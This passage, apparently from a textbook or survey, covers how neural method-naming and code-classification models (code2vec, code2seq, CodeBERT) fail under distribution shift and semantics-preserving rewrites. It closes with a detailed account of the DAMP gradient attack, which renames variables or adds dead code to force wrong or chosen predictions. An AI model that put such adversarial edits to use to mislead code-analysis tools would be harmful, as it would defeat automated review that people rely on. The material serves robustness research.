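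Jiang and colleagues also found that getters and setters, the short methods that read or change a single field, made up 48.3% of code2vec's accepted recommendations. A getter may contain only `return this.email;`, so a programmer needs little help naming it. In 19.2% of the successful cases, the name could have been copied from the method body.

Jiang and colleagues asked developers to score how hard it had been to name methods they had written, to see whether code2vec helps with the difficult ones. Code2vec rarely worked on the methods for which developers needed help. In another experiment, simple hand-written rules beat code2vec on a large dataset, with 65.25% higher precision and 22.45% higher recall in relative terms.

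These results concern the usefulness of code2vec as much as distribution shift, but they matter for shift because an average score depends on the mix of methods in the test. The model will score higher on a project with many getters than on one full of unusual algorithms, even if it handles each kind of method equally well in both. So a lower average on a new project doesn't by itself prove that the model has trouble with that project's style.

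### Separating the kinds of shift

Real projects differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference causes a fall in accuracy. The CodeS test data from Hu and colleagues separate five of these differences, though for classification rather than naming. A model reads a program submitted to a programming contest website and must identify which problem from a fixed list the program solves. The three collections are Python75, with 200,462 accepted programs for 75 problems; Java250-S, with 75,000 programs for 250 problems; and Python800-S, with 240,000 programs for 800 problems.

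The contest problem determines the right answer in CodeS, so naming conventions don't affect it and any loss of accuracy comes from a change in the inputs. This is useful for studying shift, but it means CodeS can't measure how much accuracy a naming model loses when conventions change.

For each collection, Hu and colleagues made an ordinary test set that resembles the training data and a shifted test set that differs from it in one chosen respect:

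- **Task:** the shifted programs solve problems that are not on the model's list.
- **Programmer:** they solve the same problems but come from people who wrote none of the training programs.
- **Time:** they are the newest submissions for each problem. Only Python75 has the necessary dates.
- **Token:** they contain tokens that are rare or absent in the other solutions to the problem.
- **Syntax tree:** their trees are, on average, the most different from those of the other solutions. The distance measure used here compares how two trees group their parts.

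Accuracy under the task shift must be zero because the right answer is not among the options. A naming model with a closed list also cannot predict the right name when it is missing from the list, but it can still get credit for some of the subtokens.

Hu and colleagues tested five models. One is a convolutional network that reads the tokens in order, and another is a simple network that receives only a bag of tokens. The other three, RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, are transformers that others had already trained on large amounts of text or code. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent on the ordinary test set, then on the shifted one.

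| Collection and shift | Convolutional network | Bag of tokens | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python75, programmer | 96.5 → 96.5 | 92.9 → 91.8 | 98.3 → 98.5 |
| Python75, time | 97.5 → 92.6 | 92.4 → 88.1 | 98.1 → 99.4 |
| Python75, token | 97.5 → 61.0 | 94.1 → 45.3 | 98.5 → 96.9 |
| Python75, syntax tree | 97.0 → 71.2 | 93.5 → 63.5 | 99.5 → 87.0 |
| Java250-S, programmer | 85.9 → 82.8 | 72.4 → 71.6 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
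| Java250-S, token | 89.0 → 65.9 | 76.3 → 35.3 | 96.9 → 89.3 |
| Java250-S, syntax tree | 86.7 → 75.9 | 76.0 → 50.9 | 97.4 → 88.6 |
| Python800-S, programmer | 77.2 → 66.9 | 67.3 → 63.4 | 96.2 → 97.0 |
| Python800-S, token | 79.3 → 53.8 | 71.4 → 34.5 | 97.4 → 89.9 |
| Python800-S, syntax tree | 77.9 → 77.8 | 66.4 → 67.8 | 96.2 → 97.8 |

With one exception, the changes in accuracy for RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT were within two points of CodeBERT's. GraphCodeBERT's result for the token shift in Python800-S is identical to CodeBERT's result for the syntax-tree shift and is probably a copying error in the paper. As a check, Hu and colleagues also divided the programs at random, and no model's accuracy then changed by more than about one point.

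Unfamiliar tokens harm the two simpler models most, which lose 23 to 49 points. This fits code2vec's dependence on tokens. Unusual syntax trees reduce performance in two collections but make almost no difference in Python800-S. Code from new programmers usually has little effect, although the convolutional network loses 10 points on Python800-S.

CodeBERT loses much less under the token shift and does slightly better on the newest programs than on the ordinary test set. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on several programming languages helps a model to generalise, but the transformers also differ from the simpler networks in size and design, and they may have already been trained on similar public code. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it does show that an average loss for "distribution shift" would mean little, since the same new programs can lower one model's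 score by five points without lowering another's.

The large losses also reflect how Hu and colleagues chose the programs. For the token and syntax-tree shifts, they picked the most unusual solutions to each problem, which makes these tests harsher than an ordinary change of programmer or year. But contest programs differ less than real projects do. Everyone in CodeS solves the same short problems with the same required output, whereas a new company's code can also have a different purpose, libraries and naming rules. The programmer shift in CodeS may therefore understate how much a model's performance drops on a new team's code.

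### Can a program tell that its input is unusual?

A drop in accuracy would be less of a problem if users got a warning. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how unlike the training data it seems. Hu and colleagues tested four detectors with the convolutional network. They measured AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

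The simplest detector, MSP, did best. It treats a low value of the model's highest softmax probability as a sign that the input is unusual. For programs that solved a problem outside the list, its AUC-ROC was 91.3% on Python75, 81.0% on Java250-S and 78.9% on Python800-S.

It did less well when the problem was familiar and only the code was unusual. It scored 82.8%, 68.7% and 64.5% under the token shift, and 77.9%, 60.3% and 49.7% under the syntax-tree shift. It could barely recognise code from new programmers, with scores between 48.2% and 58.1%. The highest of these was on Python800-S, where the convolutional network lost 10 points of accuracy, so most of that loss would come without a useful warning. On the newest programs in Python75, it scored 57.9%.

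The other three detectors came from research on images and text and were less reliable. ODIN scored 83.2% for new programmers in Python75 but only 61.4% for new tasks, which should be easier to recognise. It scored 62.8% on a random split of the same collection, where there was no systematic difference to detect. On new tasks in Python800-S it scored 13.1%, so it usually rated the unfamiliar problems as more normal than the familiar ones. Mahalanobis and Outlier Exposure scored between 50% and 71% on new tasks.

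MSP would be less reliable with a naming model. Several names are often acceptable for one method, and the softmax then divides the probability among them even if the body is ordinary. For the array-reversing method, reverseArray and reverse share most of the probability. A low top probability can therefore mean that the method has several good names. Code2vec can also give a high top probability when it sees only a fragment of a method, as the deletion experiments showed.

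### Names in decompiled programs

When people recover variable names from a binary program, the inputs depend on more than the programmer. The compiler, its version and its settings all affect the binary, and different decompilers produce different code from it. Take a few lines of C that add up prices:

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
    total += prices[i];
```

If the compiler does not optimise the program, the decompiled code may keep the same shape with placeholder names:

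```c
v3 = 0;
for (v4 = 0; v4 < a2; v4++)
    v3 += a1[v4];
```

At a higher optimisation level, the compiler may drop the counter and step through the memory addresses directly. The decompiled loop could then look like this:

```c
v3 = 0;
v4 = a1 + a2;
while (a1 != v4)
    v3 += *a1++;
```

The right name for v3 is total in both versions. In the unoptimised program v4 was the counter i, but in the optimised one it holds the address where the array ends, which the programmer never named. The change of settings has altered the input and also left v4 without a right name. A model trained only on unoptimised programs might give v4 the name i anyway, because v4 still controls when the loop ends.

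Optimisation can also move a short function's code into the functions that call it. The model then has to name variables from two functions as if they belonged to one. An obfuscator can break up the order of the code, for example by putting every step into one large switch statement inside a loop, with an extra variable that selects the next step. The correct names for the original variables stay the same, but much of the structure around them is new, and the extra variable has no original name.

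Researchers can reproduce the shift that compilers cause more easily than the shift that comes from human programmers. They can build the same source code with several compilers and optimisation levels and train on all the results. This covers only the tools they have, so an unknown obfuscator remains a problem.

These extra builds make the choice of split more important. If a function compiled without optimisation is in the training set and its optimised version is in the test set, the model can get the names right by recognising the function. The same can happen with a library that many programs include. A split by project keeps different builds of one project together, but researchers still have to look for shared libraries. As with JSNice, recognising known code is useful to people who examine binaries, though they usually want to understand the unpublished code.

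## Measuring brittleness by rewriting programs

If an edit changes a method's text but not its behaviour, a good naming model should usually predict the same name as before. Researchers can therefore test for brittleness by rewriting a method in this way, running the model on both versions and comparing the predictions. This approach, called metamorphic testing, does not require knowing the right name.

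Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, give the example of a method from the Hadoop project that compares two objects. code2vec correctly predicts its name, compareTo. After they rename the parameter other to var0, code2vec predicts getCount, although the body still contains a call to another method named compareTo. The new parameter name is fairly common. It occurs in the training vocabulary, and a GitHub search found more than 75,000 Java classes that use it.

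### The rewrites and their conditions

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines a rewrite as semantics-preserving if, for every input, the new program returns the same value or raises the same exception as the original, has the same effects on the outside world, and halts if and only if the original does. Each common rewrite meets this definition only under certain conditions.

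| Rewrite | Condition for keeping the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable | Every use changes, and the new name does not clash with or hide another name |
| Swap two statements | Neither writes a variable that the other reads or writes, and the order of any output or exceptions stays the same |
| Exchange for and while | The loop's update step still runs after every pass |
| Replace switch with if | The new code reproduces any case that runs on into the next one |
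| Flip a boolean variable | Every assignment and every use flips with it |
| Swap the if and else branches | The negation covers the whole condition |
| Add an unused variable | Its name is new, computing its value has no effects, and the compiler accepts a statement at that point |
| Add a log line | The extra output does not count as behaviour, and producing the message changes nothing else |

Converting a for loop to a while loop can easily change what the program does. In *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) convert a for loop that uses `continue` to skip empty entries in an array. In a for loop, `i++` runs even after `continue`. If a tool moves `i++` to the end of the while loop's body, `continue` skips it and the program loops forever at the first empty entry.

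Adding a log line does not strictly preserve a program's behavior, because printing is an observable effect. Researchers often allow it anyway because it doesn't change the method's result and programmers routinely add such lines. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, code2seq correctly names a method `indexOfTarget`, but predicts `search` after a few logging statements are added.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 different rewrites in 28 publications. Renaming variables is by far the most common, used in 25 of the publications. Twelve add dead code, nine convert between `for` and `while` loops, and five reorder statements. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of this kind of testing, warns that relying mostly on simple rewrites could leave deeper weaknesses undiscovered.

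### Four measures

Suppose a test has *N* methods and the model names *C* of them correctly. An attack then produces one rewritten version of each. Researchers use four measures to describe the result:

- **Prediction-change rate:** the number of predictions that change, divided by *N*.
- **Robustness:** the number of methods named correctly both before and after the attack, divided by *C*.
- **Accuracy under attack:** the number of methods named correctly after the attack, divided by *N*.
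- **F1 under attack:** the subtoken F1 of the predictions for the rewritten methods.

Suppose a model names 580 of 1,000 methods correctly. An attack makes 400 of those predictions wrong and also changes 200 of the 420 predictions that were already wrong. The change rate is (400 + 200)/1,000 = 60%, and robustness is 180/580 = 31%. If none of the 200 changes produces the right name, accuracy under attack is 180/1,000 = 18%. Under that assumption, accuracy under attack always equals the original accuracy multiplied by robustness, here 0.58 × 0.31.

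These counts are not enough to calculate F1 under attack, because F1 depends on how wrong the new names are. If the prediction for the array-reversing method changes from the correct name, reverseArray, to reverse, the change counts as a complete failure in the change rate and robustness, but F1 falls only from 1 to 0.67. A change to getCount would lower F1 to 0.

A model can have a high change rate and still be fairly robust if most of the changes replace one wrong name with another. It can also have a change rate of zero by predicting the same name for everything.

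### Code2vec, code2seq and a graph network

Rabin and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on method names. They used three Java collections, all split by project, with about 700,000, 4 million and 16 million methods. They trained code2vec, code2seq and a gated graph neural network on each collection, for a total of nine models. The graph network adds edges to the syntax tree, such as ones showing how data flows between variables, and then passes information between neighbouring nodes for a fixed number of steps. Rabin and colleagues built these graphs themselves, using seven of the ten kinds of extra edge in the original design.

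Their tool applied six rewrites to the test methods, changing one place at a time. For example, a method with three variables produced three renamed copies, each with one variable changed to var0 or similar. In total, the tool produced 2,822,810 rewritten methods. The table shows the percentage of them for which the prediction changed, averaged over the three collections.

| Rewrite | Rewritten methods | Code2vec | Code2seq | Graph network |
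|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 1,810,896 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 33.4 |
| Add an unused string variable | 766,974 | 33.8 | 39.2 | 38.5 |
| Swap two independent statements | 128,853 | 65.4 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| Exchange for and while | 78,358 | 52.3 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
| Flip a boolean variable | 22,466 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 32.5 |
| Replace switch with if | 15,263 | 38.4 | 32.8 | 44.8 |

Swapping statements affects code2vec most, which is surprising because the model treats path-contexts as an unordered bag. But the swap reverses paths between the two statements, and code2vec stores each reversed path as an unrelated symbol. Rabin and colleagues suggest that code2seq is less sensitive because it reads each path node by node in both directions. Sampling may also contribute. Code2vec uses at most 200 path-contexts per method, so extracting them again from a long method may replace some of them with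 others. Extracting path-contexts twice from an unchanged method would show how large this effect is.

The rows are hard to compare because they cover different methods. The tool can add an unused variable to almost any method, but only some methods contain a loop or a pair of statements that can be swapped. In further tests on the largest collection, exchanging a single loop changed code2vec's prediction in 46.5% of cases. In methods with at least four loops, exchanging a quarter of them changed it in 79.8% of cases, and exchanging three quarters changed it in 78.6%. The kind of method evidently mattered much more than the number of loops rewritten. The number of edits mattered more for renaming. In methods with at least four variables, renaming a quarter of them changed the prediction in 45.6% of cases, and renaming three quarters changed it in 57.0%.

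More training data usually made the predictions of code2vec and code2seq more stable. The share of code2vec's predictions that changed after renaming fell from 54.9% with the smallest collection to 42.1% with the largest. The graph network did not become more stable with more data.

Under all six rewrites, the change rate for code2vec and code2seq usually rose notably with the number of statements in the method. The graph network was less sensitive to length. Part of the effect probably arises because the models are less accurate on long methods, and wrong predictions changed much more easily than correct ones. Depending on the rewrite and collection, rewriting changed between 10% and 43% of code2vec's correct predictions and between 38% and 76% of its wrong ones.

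This matters for the headline figures because wrong predictions outnumbered correct ones. Rabin and colleagues also report how many predictions changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong name to another. The next table uses their breakdown to calculate the other measures for renaming one variable in the largest collection. Here a prediction is correct only if the whole name is right.

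| Measure, in per cent | Code2vec | Code2seq | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change rate | 42.1 | 47.0 | 31.9 |
| Robustness | 82.6 | 75.6 | 95.0 |
| Accuracy before renaming | 18.7 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Accuracy after renaming | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.7 |

Code2vec changed 42% of its predictions but lost less than two points of accuracy, because nearly nine in ten of the changes replaced one wrong name with another. The graph network's accuracy rose slightly. Across all rewrites and collections, an average of 23% of code2vec's correct predictions became wrong, compared with 20% for code2seq and less than 5% for the graph network. When code2vec names a piece of code correctly, a single ordinary edit will probably break the prediction far less often than the change rates suggest.

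On the largest collection, F1 fell from 37.7 on the original methods to 28.7 on the rewritten ones for code2vec, from 59.2 to 46.3 for code2seq, and from 55.2 to 27.9 for the graph network. However, each method counts once in the original scores but once for every place where a rewrite fits in the rewritten scores, so long, difficult methods have more influence on the latter. The mix of methods can also raise F1. For code2vec, it rose to 62.6 on methods whose switch statements had become if statements, presumably because that small group was easy to name. Measuring how much the rewrites lower F1 would require comparing the rewritten methods with their own originals, counted equally often.

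### Sorting programs by what they do

Wang and Christodorescu (2019), in *COSET*, tested code2vec on a task in which variable names should matter less. They collected 84,165 solutions to ten programming problems, and fourteen students and visiting scholars labelled each solution by how it worked, for example as a bubble sort or an insertion sort. A model had to choose among 38 labels. Wang and Christodorescu also tested a graph network; TreeLSTM, which combines information up the syntax tree; and DyPro, which learns from records of the program's variables as it runs.

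They applied four changes that compilers make to speed up code and four that programmers make to tidy it. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Rewrite | Code2vec | Graph network | TreeLSTM | DyPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace variables with known values | 7.4 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Delete dead code | 12.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Unroll loops | 27.7 | 19.1 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
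| Move fixed calculations out of loops | 11.7 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Rename variables | 7.1 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Simplify nested conditions | 16.3 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Remove control flags | 14.9 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Unify control statements | 22.8 | 17.2 | 19.7 | 0.0 |

These results measure how often the predicted label changed, although *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* describes them as a drop in accuracy. Accuracy falls by less than the change rate if any of the changed labels were already wrong, because changing a wrong label doesn't lower accuracy.

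Renaming changed only 7.1% of code2vec's predictions here, compared with 44.9% in the naming study. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the task probably explains much of the gap. The labels here describe the algorithm, so training rewards attention to structure more than to identifiers. There are also far fewer possible labels than method names.

Names still misled the models sometimes. Most programs in the collection use `row` for the outer loop and `col` for the inner one. When a program for printing a chessboard swapped them, all three models that read source code misclassified it. DyPro avoids such errors because a variable's name does not affect the values it takes. However, it needs a program that runs, and bugs affected it more than the other models.

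### Average case and worst case

The studies so far measure what happens after a typical rewrite. An attacker chooses the most damaging one. With *x*, *y* and *f* as before, let *Δ(x)* now stand for all the allowed versions of a method, including the original. Over the *C* methods that *f* names correctly, average robustness is

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{x} \Pr_{x' \sim \Delta(x)}\big[f(x') = y\big]$$

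where the probability is for a version drawn at random. True worst-case robustness counts a method only if every allowed version keeps the right name:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y \text{ for all } x' \in \Delta(x)\big]$$

Average and worst-case robustness can differ widely. Suppose that in every method, a variable could take any of a million names, and 1% of those names would fool the model. A random renaming would fool the model 1% of the time, so average robustness would be 99%. Worst-case robustness would be zero, because every method has 10,000 names that fool the model. An attacker who tried 100 random names on a method would have a 63% chance of finding one.

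*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* measures part of this gap for code2seq, which had an F1 of 41.4 on unmodified Java methods. The experiment uses eight rewrites, most of which have a blank to fill, such as a new variable name or the text of a log message. With the blanks filled at random, the eight rewrites applied separately lowered F1 by an average of only 1.2 points. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the eight for each method, with the blanks still filled at random, F1 fell by 11.9 points to 29.5.

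Searching for a damaging filling, instead of choosing one at random, lowered F1 further, to 24.6. The search uses the model's gradients and adapts DAMP, the attack in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. When the only rewrite was an added log line, the drop in F1 was 3.8 points with random text and 10.2 with text found by the search. When the only rewrite was renaming one local variable, a random name caused no drop and a searched name caused a drop of 2.5 points. After five rewrites in a row, F1 was 24.4 with random fillings and 15.5 with searched ones.

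A search can prove that a method is not robust by finding one version that the model gets wrong. If it finds none, such a version may still exist, so measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness for the same set of edits. In the example with 1,000 methods, 180 of the 580 correct predictions stayed correct under the attack, so measured robustness was 31%. If a better search could make another 60 wrong, true robustness would be at most 120/580, or 21%.

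Trying every rewritten version of a program would find the worst case, but this is practical only for very small sets of edits. Eight rewrites applied in sequences of five give 32,768 possible sequences, not counting the choice of names to fill in. The main experiment tried ten random sequences per method. For a model trained to resist such attacks, going from 10 sequences to 50 lowered F1 from 29.7 to 27.4, with each increase lowering it by less than the one before. This suggests that more random sampling would lower F1 only slightly further, though a different search might still find more damaging sequences. The paper also proves that finding the worst sequence is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

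### Checking that the behaviour stays the same

All of these measures assume that the rewrites preserve what the code does. Hort and colleagues checked this for 39 published rewrites, which they implemented from code shared by four earlier publications. They applied the rewrites to a collection of functions used for finding security flaws and inspected up to 20 results for each. Of the 39 rewrites, 23 changed what the code did. The original studies may not have had the same errors, because a rewrite can work on one collection and fail on another. For the same reason, a published label of "semantics-preserving" does not guarantee that a rewrite will preserve the behavior of other code.

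The mistakes can be very small. Li and colleagues list a rewrite that turns `x < y` into `!(y >= x)`. If *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, the first expression is true and the second is false. This may be only a misprint in the description, but a tool that followed it would reverse the comparison. They also replace `x += 1` with `x = x + 1` in Python, which is safe for numbers. The same pattern can change behaviour for lists, because `+=` alters the existing list, which other variables may share, while the longer form creates a new one.

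Running tests catches many such errors. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* accepts a rewrite in practice if every test in the project gives the same result as before. This check is weaker than the paper's own definition, since tests cover only some inputs. Running tests is also hard for millions of methods from thousands of projects, many of which may no longer build. Rabin and colleagues instead had two authors review their tool and inspect a sample of its output.

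### Code that a programmer might write

A rewrite can preserve behaviour and still produce code that nobody would write. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, studied this problem for models that fix bugs. They first asked four senior developers what makes a rewrite unnatural. Based on the interviews, they counted a rewrite as unnatural if it either makes the code harder to read or breaks the coding conventions of the original.

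Ten other developers then judged 1,098 rewrites of buggy Java methods, with five judging each rewrite. The rewrites were of 18 types, including some from the study by Rabin and colleagues. At least four of the five judges called 58.4% of the rewrites natural and 19.5% unnatural, and they were more divided on the rest. Agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. The judges found rewrites of whole statements the least natural, calling more than 60% of them unnatural. One example swapped the branches of an if-else chain, which introduced a negated condition and an extra level of nesting. The judges found 15.9% of renamings unnatural, and even changing v to V broke Java's conventions.

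Unnatural rewrites accounted for 24.6% of the changes in the repair models' results, and clearly natural ones for only 52.4%. Le-Cong and colleagues call the unnatural cases false alarms because developers would rarely meet them. Natural rewrites alone still changed the outcome for 8.8% to 29.4% of bugs, depending on the model, including models pre-trained on large amounts of code. Some of these changes were improvements.

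Judging the rewrites took about 60 hours of work and cost around 800 US dollars, so Le-Cong and colleagues also tried to automate it. They used cross-entropy, which measures how unexpected a piece of code is to a language model:

$$H(c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

Here *t₁* to *tₙ* are the tokens of the code *c*. The score is the relative change in *H* from the original to the rewritten code, which avoids penalising code that was already unusual. Its AUC, the measure used above for out-of-distribution detectors, was 70%. That may be good enough to filter out some odd cases in a large test, but not to replace the judges.

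Naturalness matters a great deal for predicting how often ordinary edits will cause problems, but less for measuring how a model behaves under attack, since an attacker may not care how the code looks. Results can also vary within a single type of rewrite, even a natural one. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), which tests models that look for duplicated code, finds that different versions of the same type of rewrite can expose different errors, even when the locations and number of edits are the same. A change rate for "dead code" therefore depends on which dead code the tool inserts.

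### Whether the old name is still right

In algorithm classification, the correct label depends only on what the program does, so rewriting the program without changing its behaviour doesn't change the label. A method's name also describes the method's purpose, and readers learn much of that purpose from the identifiers. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) points out that renaming variables doesn't change a program's behaviour but affects how well people understand it.

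The array-reversing method's name still fits however its variables are renamed, because the loop still shows that it reverses an array. But a programmer might use the name totalCost for a method that contains only `return price * quantity;`, where both variables are parameters. If the parameters are renamed width and height, the method computes the same number, but area is a better name. If they are renamed a and b, multiply is the most that anyone could reasonably infer. A test that still accepts only totalCost would count both sensible answers as failures. Getters have the same problem when a tool renames their fields.

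A changed prediction clearly shows a fault only when the rest of the method still supports the old name. This is usually true after adding an unused variable or swapping two independent statements. It is true of renaming only for some methods, and renaming accounts for 64% of the rewritten methods in the study by Rabin and colleagues. To separate the two cases, researchers could show people only the rewritten bodies and ask them to name the methods. If people can no longer come up with the old name or one close to it, the model should not lose credit for failing to do so.

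## Choosing edits that force a wrong name

Code2vec keeps most of its correct predictions when a tool renames one variable to something like var0. An attacker can cause far more wrong predictions by searching for names that mislead the model. Yefet, Alon and Yahav describe such a search, called DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. DAMP can carry out non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong name, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model predicts a wrong name the attacker chose beforehand.

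DAMP is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model or of a similar one. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or its training data.

### How DAMP finds a name

DAMP keeps a model's weights fixed and changes the input method, whereas training changes the weights to reduce the loss on a fixed collection of methods. For a targeted attack, DAMP calculates the loss as if the attacker's chosen name were the right one, then looks for a variable name that lowers this loss.

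An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly darker, but code2vec has no name that is slightly different from array. The model uses a name's row number to look up its embedding, and a small change to a row number has no meaning. DAMP therefore represents the name as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every name in the vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and the others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same embedding as looking it up, but the loss now has a gradient for every entry. The targeted update is

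$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta\,\nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, x, y_{\text{bad}})$$

Here *x* is the method, $y_{\text{bad}}$ is the attacker's chosen name, *θ* stands for the fixed weights, $\bar{v}$ is the one-hot vector of the current variable name, and *η* is the step size. The result is no longer one-hot, so DAMP takes the name with the largest entry. For a non-targeted attack, it uses the real name *y* and moves in the opposite direction to increase the loss:

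$$v' = \bar{v} + \eta\,\nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, x, y)$$

The entries of this gradient are easy to calculate. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's embedding, added up over every place where the variable occurs. By the chain rule, the entry for a name *w* is the dot product $e_w \cdot g$. The estimated effect of renaming *v* to *w* is then

$$\Delta J \approx (e_w - e_v)\cdot g$$

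One gradient calculation therefore ranks the whole vocabulary. For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current name is array, and the loss for the attacker's chosen name has the gradient *g* = (0.5, −0.8).

| Name | Embedding | Score | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| array | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| temp | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| ttypes | (−1, 2) | −2.1 | −2.6 |

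DAMP chooses ttypes because the attacker wants a low loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a fall of 2.6 would make the attacker's name about 13 times as probable. The step must be large enough to raise the entry for ttypes above the entry for array, which starts at 1 while the others start at 0. This happens once *η* exceeds 1/2.6, or about 0.38.

Another approach moves the embedding and then picks the real name nearest to the new point. With a step size of 1, this would move array from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.8), where the nearest name is temp. But temp lowers the estimated loss by only 0.48. Yefet and colleagues use one-hot vectors to avoid this problem.

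The estimate is accurate only for very small changes, and renaming a variable is a large one. DAMP therefore renames the variable and runs the model to check the result. If the attack has not succeeded, DAMP calculates a new gradient for the renamed method and tries again. Width and depth limit the search, where width is the number of top-ranked names to try at each step and depth is the number of steps. For code2vec both are 2, so the search tries two names and then, if necessary, two more from each of those, for at most six in total.

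The code published with *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* considers 100,000 possible names by default. Testing all of them on one variable would take 100,000 runs of the model, whereas DAMP needs at most three gradient calculations and six checks, which take no more than a few seconds. DAMP can still fail, because its search can miss a suitable name and some methods may have none.

DAMP can also add dead code. It declares an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method, then searches for a better name in the same way. DAMP cannot use gradients to choose which two statements to swap, because a swap offers nothing comparable to differentiate.

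### What the attacks look like

Yefet and colleagues demonstrate DAMP on a method that sorts the integers in a parameter called `array`. The method goes through them repeatedly, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and stops after a round with no swaps.

Code2vec correctly predicts the name `sort` for a method that sorts an array, with a probability of 98.54%. If an attacker renames `array` to `ttypes` throughout, the prediction changes to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%. If the attacker instead only adds the line `int upperhexdigits;` at the end, the prediction changes to `escape`, with a probability of 100%. The method still sorts the array after either edit.

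The attacks below target the same model. Yefet and colleagues first chose arbitrary wrong names, then searched for variable names that would make the model predict them.

| Correct name | Edit | New prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort | array → mstyleids | get | 99.99% |
| sort | array → possiblematches | indexOf | 86.99% |
| escape | txt → expres | contains | 94.99% |
| escape | txt → claimed | done | 77.68% |
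| contains | elem → upperhexdigits | escape | 99.97% |
| contains | elem → musicservice | load | 93.92% |
| count | array → orderedlist | sort | 51.55% |
| count | target → thisentry | contains | 99.99% |

Some of these results make sense. Code that escapes special characters in web addresses often needs the hexadecimal digits in capitals, and upperhexdigits leads the model to predict escape in two methods. Similarly, orderedlist might suggest sorting. But ttypes has no obvious connection to contains, so someone trying to fool the model without a search would be unlikely to try ttypes.

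The wrong predictions often have very high probabilities, even when the attack adds only one unused variable. Attention can explain this. A method with 20 leaves has 190 pairs of leaves. Adding the line `int introsorter = 0;` creates three more leaves, which raises the total to 253 pairs, and 22 of those include introsorter. If the attention scores of those 22 path-contexts are 5 above all the others, they receive 93% of the total weight. These scores are invented, but they show how an unused variable could determine the prediction.

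Yefet and colleagues found that this line worked on several methods. It changed the prediction for the array-reversing method from reverseArray to sort, with 100% probability, and did the same to a method that code2vec had correctly named indexOf. Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so the model probably learned the word from sorting code. Yefet and colleagues compare the line to an adversarial patch, an image that makes a classifier give the same wrong label to any picture containing it. But a variable name that fooled code2vec on one method rarely worked on others.

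### How often DAMP succeeds

For the main test, Yefet and colleagues attacked a code2vec model that its original developers had trained on Java-Large. They took test methods from 300 projects outside the training set and kept only those that code2vec named correctly and that had at least one local variable or parameter. The table gives the percentage of these methods on which each non-targeted attack failed, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

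| Source of the new names | Renaming one variable | Adding one unused variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.10 | 54.90 |
| Frequency in training data | 53.53 | 84.00 |
| DAMP | 6.00 | 21.83 |

DAMP found a name that changed the correct prediction in 94% of methods. Adding an unused variable was less effective. Yefet and colleagues suggest this is because it affects only a small part of the code, whereas renaming changes every occurrence of a variable. In the sorting method, for example, `array` occurs nine times.

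The 6% applies only to methods that code2vec names correctly and that have a local variable to rename. This excludes getters such as `return this.email;`, which make up a large share of the model's successes in practice. The test also counts any other prediction as a failure, even a close synonym of the right name.

Random names also did considerable damage, breaking the prediction in 66% of methods. This may seem to conflict with the earlier finding by Rabin and colleagues that renaming one variable left 83% of code2vec's correct predictions intact. The difference is that the random search had as many attempts per method as DAMP and needed only one to succeed. If it made six independent attempts and 34.1% of methods survived all of them, the average chance of surviving one attempt was at most

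$$0.341^{1/6} \approx 0.84$$

So the two results are compatible. A single arbitrary renaming usually does no harm, but someone who tries several has a good chance of finding one that does.

Targeted attacks are harder. Yefet and colleagues drew ten target names at random from those that occurred at least 10,000 times in training. They compared DAMP with two simpler methods. One uses the target itself as the variable name and then tries names with similar embeddings. The other, which they call TFIDF, uses counts from the training data to choose the variable name most closely associated with the target:

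$$v = \arg\max_{v} \frac{\#(y_{\text{bad}}, v)}{\#(v)}$$

The numerator is the number of times the variable occurs in methods with the target name, and the denominator is its total number of occurrences. All the methods had the same number of attempts. The table gives robustness in per cent. A method counts as robust here if the attack fails to make the model predict the target name, even if the model now predicts a different wrong name.

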